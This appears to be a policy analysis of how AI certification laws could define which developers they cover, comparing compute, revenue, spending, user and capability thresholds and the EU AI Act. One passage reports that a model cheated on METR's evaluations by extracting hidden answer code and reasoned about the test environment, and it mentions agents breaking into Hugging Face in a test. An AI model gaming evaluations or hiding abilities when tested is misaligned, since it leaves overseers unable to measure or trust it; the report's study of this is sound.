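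Hooker (2024) was much more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will probably fail to identify the dangerous models. At the time, she led the research arm of Cohere, a developer of relatively small models, but her argument doesn't depend on her employer.

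In the California Report, Bommasani and colleagues compared four kinds of threshold, based on the developer (such as its number of employees), on costs (such as compute), on the model (such as its test scores) and on the model's effects (such as its number of users). They preferred compute among the cost measures, but advised combining it with other measures for most purposes. They endorsed the view that "a single threshold metric is inadequate", in a passage that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in its September 2025 analysis of SB 53. They also wanted lawmakers to be able to replace the measure as well as change the number.

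Heim and Koessler are closer to the California panel on the use of compute alone than the word "best" might imply. They would use compute to start an inquiry. Mandatory certification is already a substantial duty, so requiring it of every developer above some number of operations would rely on compute more heavily than its main defenders do.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers to hard problems when it had more computation to work through them. Inference compute has since become an important source of capability, and training compute doesn't include it.

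Training has become more efficient too. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in a little over two years. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, for example, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^24 operations. It performed about as well as leading American models of the time, with roughly a thirtieth of the compute that would bring it under SB 53.

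Even a single developer's newer, better model may use less training compute than its older one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had improved GPT-5 mostly through further training after the initial stage. Epoch expected compute to rise again, so the dip was probably temporary.

These changes weaken compute as a measure of capability much more than they weaken it as a first filter. Developers can still calculate it before training, and the companies with the most capable models generally still use the most compute. However, the efficiency gains are a good reason to set the compute threshold lower and add a second test to exclude small companies. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests that a capability test may make sense later.

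A second test will matter even if the compute threshold stays at 10^26 operations. Mondaq cites projections that about 30 models will exceed that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of them will be well behind the best models of their time.

### Revenue

Revenue is the easiest financial measure to obtain because every company already calculates it. Auditors check the accounts, and publicly traded companies publish theirs. Most leading AI developers have been privately owned, so a regulator would need the power to demand their figures.

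The revenue figure itself is open to some argument. If a cloud company sells access to a developer's model for $100 and keeps $20, accounting rules can put the developer's revenue at $100 or $80, depending on which company controls the sale.

A developer learns its annual revenue only when the year ends, which is a long delay in a fast-growing industry. If a developer earns $60 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer under the state laws in January 2028, although its 2027 models may have been among the most capable in the world. Totals under the FRONTIER Act are recalculated on the first day of each month, so the Act would cover such a company sooner.

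Revenue indicates whether a company can afford certification much better than it indicates whether the company is dangerous. A revenue threshold excludes a laboratory that spends billions of dollars of investors' money before it sells anything. A June 2026 discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act had this problem. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, even the draft's basic tier required more than $50 million of revenue in the previous year, so a laboratory with no sales would not have counted as a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act dropped the revenue condition from its basic tier.

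A total revenue test can also cover companies that earn little or nothing from AI. The state laws count everything that a developer and its affiliates earn, so a supermarket group that trained one model above 10^26 operations would have the heavier duties even if the model earned nothing. Anthropic counts only revenue from AI, which would spare the supermarket group. But AI revenue is hard to calculate for a company like Google, which uses AI throughout its search and advertising business. A company near the threshold would have a strong incentive to attribute as little revenue to AI as its auditors would accept.

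### How SB 53's revenue line rose to $500 million

At the start of July 2025, SB 53 had no revenue test and covered any developer that had trained, or started to train, a sufficiently general model with more than 10^26 operations. On 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a requirement of $100 million in annual revenue, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By the 5 September version, the figure had risen to $500 million. The committee's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, *SB 53* (2025), lists the increase among changes meant to address opponents' concerns.

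Opponents of the bill included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other industry associations opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic and a large coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups supported it.

The main argument for the higher revenue threshold is cost. If certification cost $2 million a year, the hypothetical figure used earlier, it would take 2% of revenue at a $100 million company but 0.4% at a $500 million company. SB 53 requires much less than certification, so complying with it presumably costs less, which weakens the argument for setting its threshold high.

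Governor Newsom had already objected to relying on size when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. That bill, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, covered models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. He warned in his veto message that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill targeted. The July version of SB 53 addressed this possibility by requiring the Attorney General to propose a remedy to the legislature if he found that poorer developers, or those well behind the frontier, could create substantial catastrophic risk. He could not extend the law to them himself. Raising the revenue threshold increased the number of developers that might pose such a risk without being covered.

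The September version also extended the bill to smaller frontier developers. Under the July amendments, a frontier developer with $50 million of revenue had no duties. The September version gave it the basic ones, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A developer with $300 million of revenue would no longer have to publish a risk framework, but it would still have the basic duties.

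Probably few companies fell between the two figures. The 60-day training run in the earlier example would cost about $144 million at $2 per chip per hour, so a company earning between $100 million and $500 million would usually need outside investors to pay for it. The companies in this range would mostly be well-funded newcomers, for which a revenue test works worst.

### AI research spending

Research spending is a better measure for newcomers, because a laboratory has to spend money before it can build a powerful model. It also includes experiments that never become products. Epoch AI estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that only a minority of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute went into the final training runs of released models. A rule that counts each model's compute separately could miss a developer that does a lot of risky work across many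 smaller runs.

A developer can estimate its spending from a budget before the year begins, and auditors can check the total afterwards, but it is harder to decide which spending should count. The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, whether the company treats it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years. Counting it either way is useful because it stops a developer from lowering its total by changing how it accounts for computers. But because the bill includes security and evaluation, a developer just under the threshold could cross it by hiring more safety staff. A drafter could exclude those costs, but companies would then probably label as much work as possible as safety.

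Some payments are hard to value. For example, a cloud company might invest in a developer by giving it computing time, which the two could agree to price artificially low. Any spending test also misses developers that build powerful models cheaply, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule does.

Lawmakers have also used the cost of individual models, as in SB 1047. New York's original RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Such rules become looser as computing prices fall. If prices halve, the $144 million run in the example costs $72 million and falls below a $100 million threshold, although it produces the same model.

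The FRONTIER Act's sponsors present spending as the main test of size. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin says that tying coverage to substantial research investment keeps the bill focused on a handful of companies and spares startups. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the higher tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures". But the higher tiers also require revenue, so a laboratory that spent $9 billion in three years and sold nothing would have only the basic duties. The summary doesn't explain why spending that much isn't enough to trigger the heavier duties.

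### Company valuation

None of the laws and bills above uses a developer's valuation. Valuation has one advantage, because investors try to look ahead. In April 2025, for instance, they valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion, although the laboratory had no product on sale and would have counted as a tiny company under a revenue test.

A private company's headline valuation is usually the price per share in its latest share sale multiplied by its total number of shares. This figure can be inaccurate because new investors often get better terms than existing shareholders, such as the right to get their money back first. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) adjusted for such terms at 135 American companies with reported valuations above $1 billion and found that the reported figures were on average 48% too high.

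Valuation is a poor basis for a legal duty, though it might reasonably prompt a regulator to ask a company about its plans. A developer can go years without selling shares, and some have no separate valuation. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and a Chinese hedge fund financed DeepSeek. Valuations also change with interest rates and investors' moods, so a developer could enter or leave scope without changing anything it does.

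### Number of users

User numbers matter most when the harm grows with the number of people who use a product. According to Legisletter's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), the act would make developers disclose their training data sources, test results and known risks once a model has more than 10 million monthly users. It has been with a House committee since March 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Utah's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to have a child protection plan for any chatbot that had 1 million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. The Utah bill died in the state senate this year after the White House opposed it.

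South Korea requires a foreign AI company to appoint a local representative if it averages a million daily users in Korea or exceeds either of two revenue thresholds. The user threshold makes sense, because a company with many Korean users should have someone in the country whom the government can contact.

User numbers are much less helpful for catastrophic risk. One person who gets help with a biological weapon is enough to cause a disaster. A model that only its developer's staff use has no public users but can still do harm, as when AI agents in an internal test broke into Hugging Face. User numbers also come too late to determine whether a developer needs a certificate before training.

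Users can also be hard to count. A developer sees its own subscribers but may not see the customers of another company that builds its model into an app. If it publishes the model's parameters, it can't count the people who run their own copies. Even a company with good records can end up in a dispute over whom to count, as happened under the EU's rules for large online platforms. Zalando, an online fashion retailer, reported about 83 million monthly users, above the EU's threshold of 45 million. It argued in court that only people exposed to other sellers' goods should count, which would have left about 30 million. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in September 2025, partly because Zalando couldn't show which users had seen those goods.

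### What "and" and "or" do

A rule that joins two tests with "and" applies only to developers that meet both, so it covers fewer harmless companies but misses more dangerous ones. Joining the tests with "or" has the opposite effect.

Suppose each of two tests covers 80% of hazardous developers and 30% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. A rule that applies only to developers who meet both tests covers 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the hazardous developers and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the harmless ones. A rule that applies to developers who meet either test covers 96% and 51%. In practice, the measures are correlated because companies that earn more also tend to train larger models, so the difference between the two rules would normally be smaller.

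If a rule joins its thresholds with "and", a company can avoid it by staying below just one of them. A developer could avoid the state laws' heavier duties by delaying paid products to keep its revenue at $490 million, while training models as large as it liked. Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer above the compute threshold would have to keep down both its AI revenue and its research spending to avoid the rule. Cutting research spending would at least slow the work the rule is meant to govern.

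Five invented developers show how differently the existing rules can work. All money figures are annual and have stayed the same for three years.

| Developer | Training compute | Total revenue | AI revenue | AI research spending | State laws, heavier duties | FRONTIER Act, large tier | Anthropic proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | 3 × 10^26 | $4 billion | $4 billion | $5 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
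| Laboratory with no products | 2 × 10^26 | $0 | $0 | $2 billion | No | No | Yes |
| Efficient developer | 5 × 10^25 | $700 million | $700 million | $300 million | No | No | Yes |
| Conglomerate | 1.5 × 10^26 | $60 billion | $100 million | $400 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Startup | 1.2 × 10^26 | $30 million | $30 million | $400 million | No | Yes | No |

The most worrying omission is the laboratory with no products, which spends $2 billion a year and has trained a model with twice the threshold amount of compute. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act impose only their basic duties on it. Anthropic's proposal joins its criteria with "or", so the laboratory's spending is enough to bring it within scope. Anthropic may gain from a rule that burdens a rival with no income, but the reason for covering such a laboratory is still sound.

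Anthropic's version also omits two developers, the conglomerate and the startup, that have each trained a model above 10^26 operations. It would cover all five developers if it kept the "or" and lowered its spending threshold to the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion over three years. A company at that threshold could probably afford the invented $2 million certificate even without revenue, since it would cost 0.6% of the company's yearly spending.

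For certification, the most promising combination is therefore a compute threshold nearer 10^25 than 10^26, plus substantial AI revenue or AI research spending. This combination would cover more companies than the state laws do, including some harmless ones.

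## Using capability as the test

Compute, revenue and spending are proxies for danger, so a drafter might prefer to test directly whether a developer's model can do something dangerous, such as break into well-defended computer systems. Developers already do this under their own safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, reported in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds had become the most common type of threshold in these frameworks. Capability thresholds are more closely linked to harm than compute is, and easier to measure than risk.

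A model's capability is what it can do under stated conditions of prompting, tools and computation, so the same model can have a different score for every way of testing it. This makes capability harder to use as a scope test than a ship's gross tonnage, which is a single figure.

### Why one model gets many scores

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs AI tests, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two top scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

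The two scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. In the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it selected. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condensed long conversations so Astra could reuse earlier work. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

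| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A law with a 50% threshold would cover Astra on nine of these twelve results but not the other three. The best setting also isn't obvious in advance. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little reasoning, and in the other harness it did slightly better with high reasoning than with maximum.

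OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI sells access to these settings, so it had a reason to publicise the higher score, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support its explanation.

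More computation improves AI models' results on hacking tests, as it does on puzzle games. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this computation in tokens, and its paper *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* argues that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. About 8% of the narrow hacking tasks in AISI's collection took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and a few took up to 50 million. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks, the model's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, so the tests didn't show the best it could do.

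Repeated attempts explain part of this. If a model breaks into a certain system in 2% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. An attacker who can see immediately whether a break-in worked may not mind 98 failures. Someone trying to grow a pathogen might need weeks to learn that one attempt has failed, so the success rate per attempt would matter more.

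*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes a model's average performance from its upper bound. To find the upper bound, testers may need to help the model past obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability under test, such as a failed server. They can do this for a few long tasks, but not for hundreds. A scope rule based on hacking ability should probably use something close to the upper bound, even though this makes testing more expensive.

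Test results also depend on the tester's skill. Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's best performance, for instance through better prompts, extra tools or further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't state the elicitation conditions is a claim about only one test configuration. It cites 2024 work by METR, the evaluation nonprofit, in which elicitation changed the results on some tasks much more than switching model versions did.

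Finally, a model may cheat on the test. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of these a robust measurement.

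METR also saw Sol reasoning about the test environment. A model that recognises a test could hide an ability or behave better than it would in ordinary use. METR warned that if future models show much less misconduct, they may simply have learned to evade detection.

### What varying scores mean for a legal duty

A new developer can't reliably use a capability test to determine whether it needs a certificate before its first large training run, because the results come later and a forecast from smaller models is a weak basis for a legal duty. The test works better for later runs, since a law could require a developer whose existing model has a dangerous ability to get certified before training the next one. The developer would still train and internally test the first such model without a certified safety management system.

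A model can also cross a threshold after release. If a law had set a threshold of 25% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Sol would have scored below it in the official harness but above it once someone changed two settings, without any retraining. The drafter could count the best result anyone obtains under conditions ordinary users can reproduce, and give the developer an interim certificate when a new result brings it into scope.

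For open-weight models, that remedy comes too late, because the developer can't recall the copies. Before release, it would have to modify the model as a determined user could and test the result. OpenAI did something like this with its open-weight model gpt-oss by training versions of it to be more dangerous. Brundage and colleagues report that outside experts commented on drafts of the resulting risk assessment.

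Disputes about the tester would be common near any threshold. If the law covered models with a time horizon above 24 hours, Sol would be out of scope if METR counted cheating as failure, and in scope under either of the other methods. Counting cheating as failure gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, which includes the threshold. A three-hour threshold would have been just as contestable for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

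The rule or its regulations therefore need to state who runs the test, which tools and how many tokens the model gets, how to score cheating, and whether a model is in scope when only part of the range lies above the threshold. They should also require testing without the usual safeguards, since someone who steals the model might remove them. For its test of Sol, METR had access to both the normal version and one it called "railfree".

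The tester also needs legal independence. OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication and could have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A high score on a capability test is better evidence than a low one. Breaking into a system proves that a model can do so, at least under those conditions, whereas a failure may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt or stopped too soon. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests were generally not yet good enough to rule out a particular harmful capability. Most uncertain cases therefore fall outside the law if the regulator must show that a model is dangerous. If the burden is on the developer instead, the law has to say how much testing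 is enough, because no developer can completely prove that its model is incapable.

### Whether scope should depend on inference compute

Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) compares three compute-based regimes, including the EU's and a revoked US order, and finds that none bases any duty on inference compute. In his example, an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

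Adding inference compute to the training total would do little to solve this problem. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token. If a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, a 10-million-token hacking attempt takes about:

2 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 2 × 10^18 operations

That is one fifty-millionth of 10^26. The extra computation might decide whether the attempt succeeds, but it would disappear in the total.

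If a law instead counted inference by all of a model's users, the total would mostly measure popularity and would be known only long after training. This hypothetical model would reach 10^26 operations after about 500 trillion tokens. Inference compute is more useful as a test condition. For example, the rule could require testers to give the model as many tokens as a well-funded criminal group could afford.

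### A fixed test of dangerous ability

An absolute test covers any model that can do a specified dangerous thing, whatever other models can do. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" threshold for biology. A model crosses it if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is useful because the baseline doesn't rise as newer models spread. But people could reasonably disagree about how much help is "meaningful", and that vagueness is a bigger problem for a court than for a company.

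Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest a more principled way to set such a threshold. A regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, such as the largest tolerable increase in the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage with AI. Experts would then trace how a model's help could lead to that harm and estimate the capability at which the risk becomes too high, which would become the threshold. Because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, they would use them to inform the threshold but not to determine it.

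Even with a carefully chosen threshold, how to decide when a model has crossed it remains a problem, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question. The decision can take a lot of judgement. METR, for example, concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, although METR's own measurement had failed. It relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This seems a reasonable expert opinion, but a developer would have plenty of grounds to dispute a similar decision that went against it.

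Testing can also be expensive, and a small developer could spend a lot just to learn that the law doesn't cover it. Suppose a test has 200 tasks, each task needs five attempts, and each attempt uses 100 million tokens at $5 per million. The computation alone costs $500,000, a quarter of the price of the hypothetical $2 million certificate from earlier. Biology tests may also need specialists and laboratory work.

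If developers test their own models, a fixed threshold also rewards them for testing badly. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on estimated risk could encourage artificially low estimates, and the same incentive would apply to a capability score that triggers a costly duty. A developer could lower its score without falsifying anything by using a basic harness, setting a low token limit and assigning its best engineers to other work.

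One safeguard is to require testers to put in about as much effort as the people the rule is meant to guard against would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that promises to elicit capabilities using resources comparable to those of the relevant threat actors. It rates this commitment fairly well, but notes that the framework doesn't specify those resources. A legal requirement would need to set them out in figures, and the regulator would need to be able to repeat some of the tests.

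Developers also have a reason to score high, because high scores appeal to customers. A drafter could therefore treat a developer's published results as evidence that the rule covers it. This would work for hacking, where OpenAI advertised Astra's score of 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark. It would work less well for biological weapons, since no developer wants to advertise that skill, and some might stop publishing scores near the threshold.

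### When the test becomes too easy

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to full marks that it can't measure further progress. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed almost all the longest tasks in its narrow hacking collection, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The longest of those tasks is only 12 hours long, so the collection can't measure how well the models would handle harder work.

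A benchmark can saturate quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. Less than two months later, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and nearly 100% with the other harness.

Under an absolute rule, benchmark saturation does not immediately exempt any developer from certification, because a model that scores 99% is still above a threshold of 80%. But weaker and cheaper models will eventually pass 80% too, and the regulator won't be able to tell from the scores which models are much more dangerous than one that just passes. If the law names a particular benchmark, the legislature has to amend the law whenever that benchmark saturates. It would be better for the statute to name the dangerous ability and let the regulator choose the tests.

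A capability test also becomes less reliable when developers train their models on the answers, and keeping some questions secret slows this. Developers still need a rough idea of how their models would score, and a practice test without the official questions would give them one.

### Distance from the current best

A relative test covers models that are close to the best available. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it is at most a year behind the best available across many general benchmarks. They also quote a Frontier Model Forum definition that covers any general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum would accept comparisons based on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous abilities.

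A relative test adjusts as models improve, so no one has to choose a new number. It also uses general benchmarks that developers already run. But the adjustment has odd effects when the pace of progress changes.

Suppose the best model a year ago scored 60 on some combined benchmark, and the best one today scores 90. A model that scores 61 is in scope, though it is far behind today's best. If progress had been slower and today's best score were 63, a model that scored 58 would be out of scope, though it is nearly as good as the best. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope. Saturation makes the comparison worse, because a benchmark can't be used to rank the leading models if they all score 99%.

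Models also need to be compared under the same test conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. A regulator who made this mistake could greatly overestimate one developer's lead over another and might wrongly exclude the second.

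A more basic objection is that a model that can help someone attack a power station can still do so after a rival releases a better one. Defenders may have improved by then, partly by using newer models, but nobody can assume they have. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that general benchmarks can also miss a model that has one dangerous skill but is mediocre at everything else, and they suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks. They offer their definition mainly for research and policy discussion, and accept that regulators often find proxies such as compute easier to administer.

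A relative test seems most useful for certification as supporting evidence. If a developer claims that its model is ordinary, a regulator can check whether the model matches last year's best models when tested under the same conditions.

### Letting an official decide

The United States government has adopted a form of designation for its voluntary reviews of new models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack and determining the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's main electronic intelligence agency, makes the determination after consulting other officials.

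The order is unclear about whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models have crossed it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, reads it as giving the director the final decision on each model. The order lets developers ask the government whether a model under development is covered. This feature would be helpful in any scope rule, because a developer can get an answer before release even if it can't see the test.

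Hickok notes that secrecy keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. But it also keeps outsiders from knowing where the threshold is or whether the government applies it consistently, and even some of the developers' staff may lack the clearance to know. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that the government could expand or narrow the scope of its review without public notice.

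Press reports differ on how widely the review might apply. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* relays a Politico report that it would cover only top-tier American products. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency wants a much broader scope. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, officials had finalised the framework by early August but still had not published it in September. OpenAI had submitted Astra for review by then.

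Semafor's columnist thinks critics expect too much of the framework, because no agency can yet certify a model as safe and the review mainly gives the government an early look at upcoming models. This is a fair defence of a voluntary review, but it would not justify secret criteria for a mandatory certificate, since a company needs to know when it would be breaking the law.

The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. But developers may have less choice than "voluntary" implies. De Mooy reports that the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days while officials were writing the framework.

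De Mooy also suggests a way to combine secrecy with notice. The US has long published technical thresholds for export controls, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Regulators could likewise publish a compute or capability threshold that triggers a review of an AI system, and keep the detailed hacking tests secret.

Designation gives developers less reason to test weakly if the official can run independent tests, although a developer might still withhold useful information. It also saves most small companies from paying for tests, because the government chooses whom to examine. Its main drawbacks are that the government needs expertise and that designations lead to disputes, such as MetLife's successful challenge to its designation in finance. A mandatory version should give the developer written reasons, a chance to respond and a right of appeal.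 The test should also cover more than hacking, which is the only ability the order's benchmark measures.

### The EU's combination of tests

The EU's AI Act uses a capability test, a presumption based on compute, and designation to decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Providers of those models have extra duties.

Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators should evaluate with suitable technical methods. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) explains that the Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The test is relative, but the Act doesn't specify a benchmark or how close the match must be.

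The Act makes the test workable by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which a provider can calculate in advance. However, the definition, read literally, covers only models that match the most advanced ones, while the presumption covers any model above the compute threshold, even one that has fallen well behind. Hacker and colleagues note that the presumption covers many language models already on the market.

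Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for the systemic-risk class, or of knowing that it will. The duty can therefore begin before training ends, for example when a developer books enough chips for a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of the model's specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model stays in the class.

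This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which knows the model best. The developer still has some incentive to under-test, because low scores help its case for an exemption. But weak tests should make that case less convincing, and the Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. A certification law should set one and specify whether the developer can keep training while it waits.

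The Commission can also designate a model, either by itself or after an alert from a scientific panel. This could cover a capable but efficient model like DeepSeek-V3, which by the earlier estimate used about a third of the compute needed for the presumption. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for the decision:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or signs of it such as cost and energy use
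- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results of capability tests, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Only the test results measure capability even somewhat directly. The annex gives no weights for its criteria, so two officials could reasonably disagree about the same model. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and it can challenge the decision in the EU courts.

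Hacker and colleagues object to tying systemic risk to the most advanced models, arguing that a less advanced model that hospitals or banks rely on can also cause widespread harm, such as discrimination against large numbers of people. They are probably right about systemic risk in general. Their objection applies less to a developer certificate that focuses on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, where the most capable models deserve most of the attention.

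### How capability could fit into a certification rule

| Way to decide coverage | Certainty for the developer | Cost of deciding | Incentive to under-test | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute capability test | Low before training, better afterwards if the test conditions are fixed | High, especially for biology | Strong if the developer runs the test | Whether the tester tried hard enough |
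| Distance from the current best | Low, because rivals' releases move the threshold | Moderate, since developers already run many of the benchmarks | Moderate, because high scores help sales | Which benchmarks and conditions are comparable |
| Designation by an official | Low before the decision, high afterwards | Mostly falls on the government | Weak if the official can test independently | Whether the criteria and reasons were fair |
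| EU combination | High above the compute threshold, lower below it | Low unless a provider contests the presumption or the Commission investigates | Mainly affects providers seeking an exemption | Whether the provider's evidence is sufficient |

The EU's structure suits certification best, with some changes. Thresholds for compute and money would bring developers under the rules before training, and capability evidence would then correct mistakes about who should be covered. A developer above the thresholds could ask for an exemption if its model did poorly on tests that the regulator had specified and could repeat. The exemption should lapse when the developer gives the model important new tools, trains it further or starts a larger training run, since any of these could make the old results misleading.

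The regulator would need the power to designate developers below the thresholds under published criteria, even if some tests stayed secret. A strong result on a test of dangerous ability should be enough to start an inquiry. A designated developer could work under an interim certificate while it prepared for the full one. Designation would apply to the developer, rather than to a model as under the EU's rules, so it would also cover the developer's next training run.

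## Writing the counting rules

Whether a threshold of 10^25 operations covers a developer depends on which operations the law counts. A threshold based on earnings likewise depends on whose earnings the law counts, since a developer that earns $300 million by itself may earn billions together with its affiliates.

### Which operations count

A developer usually builds a model in stages. Pre-training is the first large training run, on a huge amount of data. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, selected dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and software rewards the better attempts. The developer may also use an existing model to generate synthetic data, which is text for training the new model.

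SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts computation from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". It doesn't mention synthetic data or failed runs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state a general rule that developers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, and then give examples. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

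Suppose a certification law sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and a developer uses the invented amounts below.

| Computation | Amount (10^24 operations) | SB 53's wording | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.0 | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.5 | Counts | Counts |
| Writing private synthetic data | 2.0 | Unclear | Counts |
| Training an older model whose parameters the developer merged into this one | 1.0 | Unclear | Counts |
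| Training a separate model to score attempts during reinforcement learning | 0.3 | Unclear | Doesn't count |
| A failed run whose parameters the developer discarded | 3.0 | Probably doesn't count | Probably doesn't count |
| Safety tests | 0.2 | Probably doesn't count | Doesn't count |

The EU total is 10.5 × 10^24, just above the threshold. Under SB 53's wording, the total could be anywhere from 7.5 to 10.8 × 10^24, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the developer needs a certificate.

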